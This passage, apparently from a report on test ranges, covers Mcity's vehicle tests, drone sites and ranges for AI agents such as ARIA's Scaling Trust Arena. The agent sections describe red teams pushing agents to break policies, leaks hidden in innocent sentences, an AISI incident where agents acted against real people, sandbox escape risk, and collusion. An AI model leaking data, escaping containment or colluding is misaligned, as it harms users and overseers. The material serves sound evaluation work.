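*Automated Vehicles 3.0 Guidance Continues Green-Lighting Innovation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the decision. It argued that a handful of proving grounds couldn't cover the variety of places and weather that automated cars must handle, and that tying money to them would encourage their managers to lobby for more. The point about variety is right, but it is only a reason not to rely on tracks alone. Tracks are built for repeating dangerous situations under known conditions,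 which is hard to do on public roads, however many are available.

The tracks did not depend on the designation, and both GoMentum and the American Center for Mobility appear in Webster and colleagues' survey six years later. The withdrawal removed the federal backing for sharing results, which would have mattered more to outsiders than the designation itself. Someone choosing a site now can treat the old designation as evidence of good planning in 2016, but of little else.

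### Mcity's two-part vehicle test

Mcity has published a full assessment procedure, which is more useful than a label. An early version, the "ABC Test", had a library of 50 common crash-causing situations, and Mcity demonstrated seven of them in 2021, according to Michigan Engineering's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, which has two parts.

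The Driver Licensing Test covers known situations. It works like this:

1. The testers choose the situations. Liu and colleagues used 14, which account for 71.5% of crashes in the urban conditions they were testing for.
2. They describe each one with a few numbers. For a car that cuts in, these are the gap and the difference in speed when it starts to change lanes.
3. They collect human examples, in this case 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic.
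4. They calculate how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a crash, and compare that with how hard people brake. Braking that matches the hardest 1% of human examples makes a case high-risk. The next 9% are medium and the next 70% low. The testers drop easier cases, and those that demand more than any human managed.
5. They spread test cases over the three grades, with more in the high-risk region. The cut-in has 46 cases.
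6. They run each case three times. One collision fails the case, one failed case fails the situation, and one failed situation fails the whole test.

In step 4, a car closing on a slower one at u metres a second from g metres away must brake at u²/(2g) metres per second squared or harder to avoid hitting it, ignoring reaction time. For a closing speed of 10 metres a second and a gap of 20 metres, that is 2.5 metres per second squared. Halving the gap doubles the required braking to 5.

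On the track, the other car is a dummy on a low robotic platform that the tested car can drive over without damage. The platform and the tested car both carry precise positioning receivers, and the platform adjusts its movement until the gap and speeds match the planned case. The tested car receives no information from the testers and has to use its own sensors, so they can test a commercial vehicle without its maker's help.

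Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, on the full set in simulation. It passed 6 of the 14 situations. It passed all 50 cases where a pedestrian used a crossing but failed 26 of the 33 where there was no crossing. One of those failures was an easy case in which the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but the program braked late and weakly. It also failed all 51 cases where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane.

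On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, which covered two situations. The tests demonstrated the method but provided little evidence of the car's reliability. Even if the ten cases had been drawn independently at random, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 26%.

The pass mark is lenient because only collisions count. A car that stops a hand's breadth from the dummy passes, whereas the harbour staff would fail a workboat that waited until the last moment. There are also only three repeats, so a car that crashed one time in five in a particular case would still pass that case about half the time.

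The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to find dangerous situations that nobody specified in advance. The car drives whole laps of a simulated Mcity among other vehicles whose behaviour varies from lap to lap. Since ordinary traffic produces a crash only about once in 333,000 miles, the testers use importance sampling, which means they make dangerous behaviour more common and then correct for it. They give each crash a weight, W = P/q, where P is the probability of the other drivers' actions in natural traffic and q is their probability in the test. The estimated crash probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of laps.

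Suppose a driver would run a particular red light once in 100,000 opportunities. The testers multiply such probabilities by up to 3,000, and at that maximum the driver runs the light three times in 100. If this was the only probability changed in that lap, a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. This weighting lets the test expose the car to danger thousands of times more often and still estimate the crash rate in natural traffic.

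However, it refers to the simulator's version of natural traffic. Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. But they had used the same records to tune the simulated drivers' inattention, so the close match is partly a result of the tuning.

Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe crashed an estimated once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that testing from a list of situations would probably have missed. When a car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, the program planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The program's predictions also ignored traffic signals, so the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light.

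The crash rate excludes laps where the car got stuck, and it doesn't test sensing, because the testers gave the program the true positions of the other vehicles. They did the same on the track, where a real Lincoln drove round an otherwise empty Mcity among virtual cars and collided with one that ran a red light. Plymouth's range measures sensing first, but a claim about a complete vehicle needs evidence on both sensing and driving.

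Other teams have used parts of the procedure. Wang, Rahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle*, combined the licensing test with another scoring method and found promising performance from Autoware.ai, an older relative of the same program. A result therefore means little without the software version and the test cases. Mcity has also tested a shuttle for disabled and elderly people in Detroit, according to Future Transport News. An opinion piece in The Hill, written from Mcity's side, reports that the licensing test found deficiencies in several commercial systems and that other suitably equipped sites could run it.

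### Drone sites and corridors

The United States has nine federal drone test sites. Congress ordered the first six in 2012, and flights began there in 2014, according to the *UAS Test Site Program* of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The FAA added a seventh in 2016. These first seven are in Alaska, North Dakota, New Mexico, Nevada, New York, Texas and Virginia. Their main purpose is to verify that drones and the procedures for flying them are safe before the drones enter shared airspace.

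Staff at the sites help customers plan operations, write safety cases, apply for exemptions from the flying rules and run test flights. The work has included package delivery, infrastructure inspection and traffic management for several drones at once. The sites also fly for their states, for example in search and rescue. This range of services is useful to a small developer, but combining advice with testing raises the same doubt about independence as it does at LNE.

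In January 2026 the U.S. government added the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation as drone test sites, the first new ones in nearly a decade. They are to gather safety data on flights beyond the operator's sight, cargo delivery, flights with several drones and increasingly autonomous flight, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Duffy & FAA Administrator Bedford Announce Two New Designated Sites* (2026). One official mentioned carrying medical supplies to remote tribal lands, for which distance matters more than complicated manoeuvres.

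Drone corridors are built for long-distance flights. New York's runs about 50 miles between Syracuse and Rome and has radar and other ground sensors to detect aircraft that a distant operator can't see. Michigan announced another corridor in 2025, which will link to the University of Michigan's proving ground, according to The Droning Company's *Michigan Launches M-Air Research Skyway* (2025).

Britain's corridor project was more ambitious and has ended badly. Project Skyway was to connect six English cities, including Oxford, Cambridge and Coventry, with 165 miles of drone routes by 2024. *Where Drones Fly Free* describes the plan, in which ground sensors would monitor the traffic so that drones didn't need their own. Altitude Angel, which was to supply the traffic management, built sections of the corridor but has filed for administration, according to UAS Vision's *Altitude Angel Files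 for Administration*.

The trial ended in January 2025, and on 7 October Altitude Angel entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. A columnist in Commercial UAV News that month saw no clear path to commercial use, called Skyway's future uncertain, and blamed mounting losses and slow regulators. An official evaluation of the wider programme that included Skyway also found regulatory delays, as well as a lack of commercial focus and missing infrastructure, according to sUAS News' *Britain's Future Flight revolution stalled by red tape* (2026). After the insolvency, the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's regulator, warned in *Altitude Angel going into administration* (2025) that the company's products would no longer have the same manual checking or support. Anyone planning a long series of trials should ask what happens to the site if one supplier fails.

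A British developer can still test without a permanent corridor. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the operator Skylift flew several drones at once across the Solent, a busy stretch of water, in June and July 2025. Skylift used a temporary danger area, airspace that the regulator restricts for a set period, and coordinated the flights with the coastguard, police and air ambulance.

Restricted airspace is safer, but it removes the encounters needed to show that a drone can avoid other aircraft. In an earlier plan for a zone about 8 kilometres long south of Reading, Altitude Angel intended to work up to these encounters by flying first within the operator's sight, then at extended range, then out of sight in closed airspace, and only then among ordinary aircraft. That order would suit most drone trials, because each stage removes one protection, so testers can tell which removal caused a problem.

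Ground sensors also complicate the claim. If towers beside the route detect a light aircraft and signal the drone to move, the result depends on both the drone and the towers. The developer can't use it to claim that the drone will avoid aircraft over a valley with no towers. Similarly, a purchasing agent's score depends partly on its tools.

### Matching the site to the claim

| | Sea area | Closed track | Drone site or corridor |
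| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator controls | The date, the area and any hired vessels | Road layout, signals, other road users and some weather | The route and, in closed airspace, who may enter |
| What the staff measure | Both vessels' tracks, sensor performance, wind and waves | Positions, speeds, braking and collisions | Flight paths, other aircraft and radio links |
| Who else is present | Staged vessels and sometimes passing traffic | Dummies, virtual cars or staff, and the public at a few sites | Nobody in closed airspace, ordinary aircraft in shared airspace |
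| What such ranges have produced | Staged demonstrations and recordings of sensors and traffic | Mcity's procedure, with published failures and crash rates | Test flights, safety cases and operating procedures |
| Claims it suits | Giving way and detecting objects in real waves | Reacting to a specified hazard, many times over | Flying far out of sight and coping with a lost link |

A good rule is to list everything needed for the failure in the claim to happen, then book the most controlled site that has all of it. Testing whether the car brakes too late for a child takes a road, a dummy and a set speed. A closed track has all three, and nothing on a public street would improve the test. If the worry is that spray hides a small launch from the workboat's cameras, the test needs spray and has to be done at sea. If a drone might lose its radio link 10 kilometres out, the site must let it fly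 that far.

Sometimes a trial needs members of the public who behave as they normally would. Most closed sites can't supply them, so the team will have to test the machine's reactions at the range and collect the rest of the evidence for its claim elsewhere. Before paying a deposit, the team should also ask the range's operator for a sample of ground-truth data from an earlier trial, with the measurement error stated. If the operator can't provide one, the team will have to bring its own instruments.

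## Building a range for AI agents

A range for AI agents is mostly software, so its builders have to create the kind of surroundings that a fjord already has, such as tides and passing ferries. For a mock company, they have to simulate a supplier who answers emails late, a bank that rejects a payment, and a clock that shows the agent the day and time.

### The parts and their physical counterparts

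| Part of the agent range | Example for a purchasing agent | Closest match on a physical range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Restock printer paper by Friday, with starting records and pass criteria | The scenario |
| Tools and mock services | A stock system, an email account and a payment service that moves no money | The track, with its roads and signals |
| Other agents and simulated users | Suppliers, colleagues and a fraudster | The traffic |
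| Logging | A record of every request and reply | The instruments |
| Reset | Restoring the database, the inbox and the clock | Bringing the boat back to its starting point |
| Scoring | A program that checks the records | The staff who apply the pass mark |

Mock services have to fail the way real ones do. Suppose a payment service accepts a payment, but the connection drops before it can reply. A careful agent checks whether the payment went through before trying again, while a careless one tries again without checking and pays twice. Both agents would pass a test in which the mock service always replies at once.

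The traffic is harder to build. A scripted supplier sends the same replies every time, which makes runs easy to compare, but an agent can't negotiate with it. A language model can negotiate, but it will behave differently from run to run and may be a poor stand-in for a person. Another developer's agent has its own goals, and its developer may change it without warning. A range will probably need several kinds of traffic, with scripts for testing simple rules and live opponents for testing negotiation.

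Logging works best where the agent's requests enter the mock services, because the record then doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. However, if the agent runs on its developer's computers, this log won't show which model produced the requests or whether a person helped. This problem will arise in the Scaling Trust Arena, because ARIA doesn't want the arena to host agents.

A reset has to restore everything the last run could have changed, including the agent's notes to itself and the other agents' memories. If a supplier's agent remembers that the buyer overpaid last time, the next run is a different test. Staff can compute a digital fingerprint of the stored data before each run and refuse to start if the fingerprint has changed.

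Creating environments is "long and arduous", according to Adiga's (2026) slides on an arena where automated attackers and defenders would fight over computer networks. Adiga proposes a framework for specifying environments, along with attackers and defenders designed to work in any of them. For a mock company, the specification might be a single page that lists 40 staff and three suppliers, one of which often delivers late. A program would then generate the company's records, and the builders could make a hundred different companies by editing the page.

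### The Scaling Trust Arena

The Arena is ARIA's planned physical site in Britain where AI agents will run small businesses under attack. It will have its own small economy. According to ARIA, the agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Attacking teams, called red teams, will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses.

A range for AI agents is meant to test whether an agent can deal with strangers without breaking its owner's rules. For example, a purchasing agent might have to agree a price without revealing the most it can pay. ARIA's *Programme Thesis* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from making agents more intelligent or better aligned with their users, and predicts progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

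ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. Andon Labs already makes Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business for a year, negotiates with suppliers and handles disruptions. The score is the final bank balance. A version with several competing agents allows price wars and trade, according to AI Engineer, which profiles companies in the field. Andon Labs has also opened a real shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna sets the stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose the two people who work at the till. The Arena needs more than one score, because a bank balance is easy to check but doesn't show whether an agent broke a rule to earn the money.

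#### Benchmarks and live challenges

The Arena will offer benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark is a self-contained test of one ability that anyone can download and run at home, with no other agent present. A challenge is a live session in which several agents each receive a task and a security policy, a set of rules such as never leaking customer data. Afterwards the agents report what they completed, and the Arena scores them.

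A benchmark resembles a workboat's forty crossings with a hired launch. A challenge is more like sending the boat into a harbour where every other skipper has a delivery to make and one of them is trying to cause a collision. The challenge better tests how the boat responds to other people's plans, but the result depends on which skippers are there that day.

ARIA may run a challenge several times to get statistically significant results. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't make up for having too few different attackers. Suppose three red teams attack an agent 100 times each, and the results within each team have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for repeated purchasing requests, the 300 sessions are equivalent to 300/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about six, independent sessions. Recruiting a fourth capable team would add more information than another hundred attacks by the first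 three.

#### A challenge worked through

ARIA's example challenges fall into two groups. The structured ones have a known goal and a clear measure of success. In one, agents hold private lists and earn points for finding the items their lists share, but lose points if any agent learns more than that. For example, a manufacturer and a supplier might want to know which customers they have in common.

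The manufacturer's agent could send its whole list, which would complete the task and give away every customer. It could refuse to send anything, which would be safe and useless. Replacing each name with a code from a standard scrambling formula isn't enough either, because the supplier could scramble every firm in the phone book and look for matches. Cryptographers have a better method, called private set intersection. A common version works like this:

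1. Both agents use the same public formula to turn each name x into a number h(x).
2. The manufacturer raises its numbers to a secret power a, the supplier raises its numbers to a secret power b, and they exchange the results.
3. Each agent raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and sends them back in the same order.
4. They compare the final numbers. Since (h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a, a customer on both lists produces the same number twice.

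The calculation uses a number system that makes it impractical to work backwards to the names, so the other customers stay hidden. The challenge would test whether the agents discover, without being told about this method, that they need something like it.

Scoring a leak is harder than scoring a stock figure. The method above reveals the length of each list, so the rules must specify whether that counts as a leak. An agent could also hide a customer's name in an innocent-looking sentence. The range's operators wrote the lists, so they can search the transcript for the names on them. They could also ask the other agent afterwards to guess the hidden customers, and check whether its guesses are better than chance.

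Another structured example requires proof that a robot performed a particular action. For this, the Arena needs physical ground truth as well as a database. If an agent reports that its machine packed twelve boxes, the staff need to check the count with a scale or camera that the agent can't alter.

The unstructured challenges set a simple goal and leave the strategy open. In one, an agent must make a profit from a physical product by dealing with suppliers, manufacturers and customers. In another, teams of robots map a disaster site while some of the agents share false information. ARIA intends to choose one unstructured challenge as the programme's main demonstration, but has not committed to any of these examples.

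#### Scoring usefulness and security

ARIA proposes to score each agent's utility (its ability to complete tasks) separately from its security (its ability to respect the policy). It gives the example of an agent that never leaks anything but has little utility, because it never interacts with anyone. ARIA thinks most current agents are useful but insecure.

Suppose that in 100 sessions agent A completes 90 tasks and breaks its policy in 20 sessions, while agent B completes 60 tasks and breaks its policy in 2. Ranking them requires deciding how many completed tasks to subtract for each session with a breach. If that number is k, the agents' totals are 90 − 20k and 60 − 2k, so A ranks higher only when k is below about 1.7. A stationery shop might set k at 1 and choose A, while a clinic that handles patient records would set it far higher and choose B. Publishing the completion and breach scores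 separately lets each buyer choose its own k.

The two scores don't show how often an agent did both. Agent A completed its task in 90 sessions and kept to its policy in 80, so it did both in between 70 and 80 sessions. A buyer would want the exact figure, and the Arena could easily publish it.

ARIA also plans secondary scores for the cost of completing a task and for performance across different challenges. Red teams score only by making other agents break their policies. A high security score is therefore less convincing when the attackers are weak, so the leaderboard should show which teams attacked each agent and how often.

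#### Changing the challenges every quarter

Every quarter, ARIA plans to record the best agents and red teams, along with other key measures, and it may add or retire challenges. Changing the challenges stops teams from preparing for the same test for years, but it makes progress harder to measure. If the average security score rises from 70% to 80% just after ARIA retires the hardest challenge, the agents may be no better than before.

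ARIA will enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team, which could solve part of this problem if ARIA leaves them unchanged. A fall in the baseline agent's score from 50 to 40 would suggest that the new quarter was harder, so a rise in everyone else's scores would be stronger evidence that they had improved. Keeping two or three challenges for a whole year would provide a second check.

Rule changes can also decide who wins. The *Programme Thesis* proposes a Challenge Oversight Board to adjudicate these changes, with members from universities, industry and civil society. It also asks who would need to be on the board for competitors from other countries to trust it.

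#### Its present state

In March 2026 ARIA expected to test a public version over the summer and launch in October, but the opening date is now early 2027. The March plan was to start with a digital Arena, then add simulations of physical tasks, and later robots. ARIA has published an initial specification for comment. The scoring was still a proposal in March and could change again, so outsiders can judge only the design for now.

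*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes economies of AI agents partly by how permeable they are, meaning how far they connect to the human economy. The Arena will be more permeable than a mock company with invented money, since its agents are to sell real goods. This makes customer behaviour realistic, but if a customer receives the wrong parcel, the staff can't undo the mistake by resetting the test.

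### Other public ranges and tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. One group of participants supplies private datasets, each with a task, and another supplies models. NIST runs the models on data that their developers have never seen, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. AITE began with only three tests and results from a single model, but NIST (2026) hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases.

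NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on public safety events. In each trial, a model receives text and an image and replies in text. These are not agent tests, because the model uses no tools and nothing changes in response to its answer. AITE therefore has the measurement and scoring parts of a range, but no environment for an agent to act in and no other actors for it to respond to.

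Its scoring could still be useful for agents. The public safety test uses a detection cost function, which conventionally weights missed events and false alarms by the harm they do, then adds them up. A purchasing range could weight errors the same way, since an unnecessary box of paper costs less than a production line that stops for lack of parts. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting performance on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

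Two other American efforts are less developed. The National Science Foundation began its initiative for AI-ready test beds in 2024 with planning grants, which pay researchers to design a test bed and find partners for it. The test beds are meant to let researchers study new AI methods in secure but realistic settings. The TEST AI Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would have NIST work with the Department of Energy on test beds for AI. The department would be a useful partner because its laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers.

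The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are already open, but they suit an agent that works on a farm or in a hospital better than one that negotiates with strangers. The EU also plans a facility for generative AI, which would be a better place to test a purchasing agent.

Governments have more experience with cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of computer networks where people practise attack and defence. The US National Cyber Range began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia holds an annual exercise, Locked Shields, in which national teams defend simulated systems against live attackers. A cyber range has nearly all the parts an agent range needs. The network serves as the track, simulated office workers provide the traffic, and staff record what crosses the network and restore it afterwards. But cyber ranges are usually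 used to train soldiers and security teams. Testing an agent takes hundreds of runs from the same starting state, and commercial developers may not be allowed in.

National AI institutes have tested agents together without building a common site. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led work on cybersecurity. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank models. Their group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and NIST reports that it has published a list of key practices and open questions. Developers still have no shared site they can book, but agreed methods help a range's customers because two laboratories can then check each other's results.

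A newer British project may come closer, though it is only a pilot. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2 December 2026) reports that the company Conscium will test agents among simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment.

### Five requirements that conflict

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, wants to pay for ranges where many agents deal with each other over long periods. It asks for environments with realistic tools, memory, communication channels and economic constraints. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists five requirements:

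- A scalable range can hold a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- A high-fidelity range captures how the most advanced agents behave, instead of using crude substitutes.
- An externally valid range comes with a principled account of when its results apply outside and when they don't.
- A safe range lets researchers study dangerous group behaviour without letting it escape.
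- A reproducible range lets different researchers compare their methods.

The Foundation itself points out the conflict between scale and fidelity. If 1,000 purchasing agents in a simulated market each call a language model 200 times a day for 90 simulated days, one run takes 18 million calls. At a penny each, that costs £180,000, and twenty runs cost £3.6 million. A model that costs a twentieth as much would bring one run down to £9,000, but agents using this smaller model might accept prices that agents using the larger one would refuse.

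The Foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate the advanced ones. To check them, researchers could run a market of 20 agents once with each kind of model and compare prices, failed deals and broken rules. Similar results would be encouraging, but some problems appear only with many agents. For example, a thousand agents rushing to one supplier could empty its warehouse where twenty might not.

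Fidelity also conflicts with safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it. After an incident in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access that it put in place before restarting most testing. Blocking more websites makes an escape less likely but leaves the agent with fewer of the tools a real attacker would use. Builders can copy the most useful sites into the range, but someone has to keep the copies up to date.

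Results are easiest to reproduce with frozen software and invented customers, but real markets have neither. Reproducing them also gets harder as a range grows. In a market of a thousand agents, one late reply can change who buys first, then the price, then every agent's next decision, so two runs from the same starting state may end differently. Researchers can still compare methods if they repeat each run and publish the spread of results, but the repeats add to the cost.

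A test environment can have high fidelity but little external validity. Testers could learn little about hospitals, for instance, from a perfect copy of one furniture maker's purchasing system. Data from real deployments could help, and the Foundation invites proposals that use it to design environments and check their validity. A firm's records would show, for example, how often suppliers deliver late or change a price after agreeing it.

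No single environment is likely to meet all five requirements well. The Arena's split into benchmarks and challenges makes sense because the downloadable benchmarks can be reproducible and safe, while the live challenges supply real opponents. A builder with less money could similarly run a large, cheap market of small models and a small, expensive market of advanced models. Findings that appear in both markets deserve more confidence than those from only one.

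### Testing agents from several organisations together

A firm can test its own purchasing agent thoroughly and still not know how it will behave among other firms' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this the joint evaluation gap. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with funding from the Australian government. It concerns marketplaces and other shared environments where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. No participant can inspect everyone's agents, so none can test the whole system alone.

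Reid and colleagues propose that the participants' agreement require every organisation to take part in joint tests as a condition of joining. The marketplace would provide a shared testing environment, isolated from real business but close to deployment conditions, and the participants would share the results. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its publication does not commit the government to any action.

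One of their examples shows what a joint test could catch. A company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, somebody notices and lowers the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal for more than the new limit. By then the seller has a binding order, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

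To recreate this, the range's staff would lower the limit halfway through a negotiation and watch what both sides did. The buyer's agent should check the limit again before it commits. The two agents should also exchange a structured statement of the terms, and the marketplace should hold the deal for a cooling-off period in which a person can cancel it. The buyer could test the first safeguard alone, but testing the other two also requires the seller and the marketplace.

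Other failures involve no faulty agent. Reid and colleagues describe customers' agents that all switch to the cheapest seller at once. Suppose 1,000 agents buy electricity from two sellers, one charging £100 and the other £99. All of them choose the second, which can't meet the demand and raises its price to £101. They all move to the first, which then raises its price too. The cycle continues even though each agent would pass a test of whether it finds the best price.

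Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting purchase. A joint test on a range could show which kind of delay works before marketplace operators try one on paying customers. If every agent waits exactly one day, the crowd may arrive a day later, but if the delays vary at random over a month, about 33 customers move each day and the seller has time to respond.

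A joint range would also have better records than a real marketplace. Reid and colleagues want each organisation to sign the log of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can combine the logs after a failure. They point out that a signature commits the organisation to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. The range's staff have an independent record of every message, so they can check whether an investigator using the signed logs would have found the right cause.

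Where no joint range exists, or a firm doesn't yet know which other agents its own will meet, Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a variety of simulated counterparts. They consider this weaker evidence because it depends on the firm's guesses about how others build their agents. Copies of the firm's own agent are easy to use but may share its habits and blind spots. Problems such as deceptive bargaining and tacit collusion, where agents keep prices high without agreeing to, arise only among agents whose goals really differ.

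The main obstacle is likely to be commercial. A supplier that enters its agent in a joint test may let customers and rivals learn how the agent bargains. The range's operators could share failures and keep negotiating strategies private, but participants would have to agree before the first session on what counts as each. Reid and colleagues list arenas for several independent participants as an open problem, and note that someone still has to work out how organisations would register and enter their agents.

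### Shared interfaces

An agent can't use a range until somebody connects the two. Each new benchmark tends to have its own way of starting a task, passing information to the agent and returning a score. *CUBE* (2026), a proposal for a common standard, calls the work of connecting to each one an "integration tax". Platforms that run benchmarks add to this work, because each has its own interface too. They compete on how many benchmarks they have connected, which has little to do with the quality of the tests.

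If 10 platforms each run 40 benchmarks, and each pairing needs its own connection, programmers have to write 400 connections. With a common standard, they write one for each platform and one for each benchmark, 50 in total. Adding another benchmark then takes one new connection instead of ten.

*CUBE* builds on two existing interfaces, MCP and Gym. MCP is a protocol that lists the tools available to a language model and carries the model's requests to them. Gym comes from reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. A program using Gym resets the environment, sends it an action, and receives a new observation and a reward. For the mock company, the reset would restore the stock records, the action might be an order for paper, and the reward would be the score.

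The standard has separate layers for tasks, benchmarks, packages and registries. Someone can therefore correct one purchasing task without changing how the collection is installed, or list a benchmark in a new catalogue without changing its tasks. A platform could use the same wrapped benchmark to test agents, train them or generate data.

A standard saves work only if people adopt it, and CUBE already has a rival in AgentBeats, a project involving Berkeley that has proposed its own approach to a common interface. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem among the companies that sell agent software. If these companies adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, their customers' agents may not be able to use the same marketplace. The Arena will have standard slots for new challenges, but ARIA does not intend to impose a single communication protocol or agent design.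 That makes it easier for competitors to enter but leaves more translation work for whoever runs the site.

A common interface alone doesn't make scores comparable. As with ERP-Bench, scores depend on the agent's tools, so a range has to report the tools even if every agent connects through the same standard. A shared wrapper can also spread mistakes. If it drops the last line of a supplier's email, and that line gives the delivery date, every platform that uses the wrapper will mark good agents down for not finding the date. After connecting a benchmark, the staff should therefore repeat Rana and Ivanov's checks with an idle agent and a known answer.

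## Paying for the range and setting the terms of access

After building a range, a funder has to pay to run it every year. Suppose a harbour town opens a small sea range. The radar, masts and control room cost £2 million and last ten years, so the town has to save £200,000 a year to replace them. Staff, a crewed launch, insurance and repairs cost another £500,000 a year, even if nobody books. If customers book 100 days a year, the town must charge £7,000 a day to cover all this. If they book only 40, the price rises to £17,500, which would probably drive more of them away.

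A building grant covers the first £2 million but none of the £500,000 in running costs. A range for AI agents can also be expensive to run, even though it has no masts to replace. Staff have to write new tasks, update the mock services and keep intruders out, and somebody has to pay for the language models.

### Where the money has come from

Plymouth's sea range got its communications network through a £1.8 million regional grant. In return, Plymouth City Council promised free use for "eligible businesses" and forecast up to 100 jobs. Heart of the South West LEP's *Smart Sound Connect* (2022), from the regional partnership that awarded the grant, also includes academics and government bodies in the offer of free use. This saves visiting firms money, but they still need a boat, a crew and insurance.

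Funders share the cost of larger schemes. Government and industry put an initial £200 million into Britain's vehicle test sites. The European Commission and national governments have put over €220 million into the EU's four AI facilities, or about €55 million per facility on average. Co-funding gives each partner a reason to want the site used, but each will also want a say in what it offers and where it is located.

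The United States gave its drone test sites a designation and permission to fly, but no operating budget. The sites had to rely on customers' fees, state money, research grants and commercial investment, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Congress later provided $6 million in matching funds for companies that test at the sites, rather than for the sites themselves, and the FAA still offers companies such funding. The ten vehicle proving grounds also received a federal designation but little federal money.

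ARIA chose a contract for the Scaling Trust Arena and invited bids in March 2026, with a budget of about £10 million over three years from a £49.8 million programme. The first contract was to last 12 months, with extensions that depend on performance. ARIA would reimburse the contractor for time and materials, so a small contractor would need enough cash to cover these first. A short first contract makes it easier to drop a poor operator, but competitors can't be sure that the site will still be available in the second year.

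ARIA also proposed prizes of £250,000 a quarter, shared among the active challenges, and a £1 million grand prize each season. Split evenly among five challenges, the quarterly money would be £50,000 each. A team with a one in ten chance of winning that would get £5,000 on average, which may not cover its model bills. ARIA doesn't promise to even out differences in computing budgets, so richer teams can afford more attempts, though it may design some challenges to reward cheaper entries.

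### What happened when Plymouth's grant ended

The £1.8 million went to the Marine Business Technology Centre, a partnership of the council, two universities and two marine research bodies. Computer Weekly's *Plymouth to host world’s first 5G ocean-based marine testbed* describes it as a £4.5 million partnership supported by the European Regional Development Fund. IMarEST's *5 years of innovation at the Marine Business Technology Centre* reports that the fund gave the centre one more year in July 2022 and that the centre closed in 2023.

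The range continued after the centre ended, led by Plymouth Marine Laboratory, one of the partners, and more public money followed. A University of Plymouth project spent £1.2 million extending the range under water. In April 2026 the British government announced £50 million for test facilities, a new authority to help firms run trials, and 60 college and university courses (*£50 million boost for defence businesses in Plymouth and the South West*, 2026), so the range will get only part of that money. The University of Plymouth also leads a partnership with up to £20 million for autonomous systems across the region, and lists the range among the test areas.

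Plymouth therefore replaced one grant with others, and nobody has found out whether customers would have paid enough to keep the range open. The change of funder could also affect who gets to use the range. A civilian workboat firm should ask whether defence users take priority when both want the same week.

It is hard to judge what the first grant achieved. When it ended, Plymouth City Council counted 97 businesses supported by the centre, another 156 it had engaged with, and 35 grants awarded. The centre's director told IMarEST that it had supported over 400 businesses. On a budget of £4.5 million, the council's figure works out at about £46,000 per business supported and the director's at about £11,000. Neither count measures use of the range, because the centre also helped with other work, including an electric ferry and a virtual-reality film about plankton. A count of days on the water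 would have been more useful to the next funder.

### The 2020 audit of American drone sites

GAO's audit of the seven drone sites that existed at the time is the best public evidence on how much developers use a shared range and what the government learns from it. The auditors analysed flight records from April 2015 to December 2018 and interviewed 18 customers and staff from every site.

The sites reported 14,917 test flights and over 440 public and private customers. The number of flights per year peaked at 6,008 in 2016, then fell by more than half in two years.

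| Site | Flights in 2016 | Flights in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | 1,176 | 760 |
| New York | 688 | 777 |
| Alaska | 309 | 410 |
| Texas | 1,432 | 364 |
| North Dakota | 1,595 | 199 |
| New Mexico | 3 | 188 |
| Nevada | 805 | 90 |
| **Total** | **6,008** | **2,788** |

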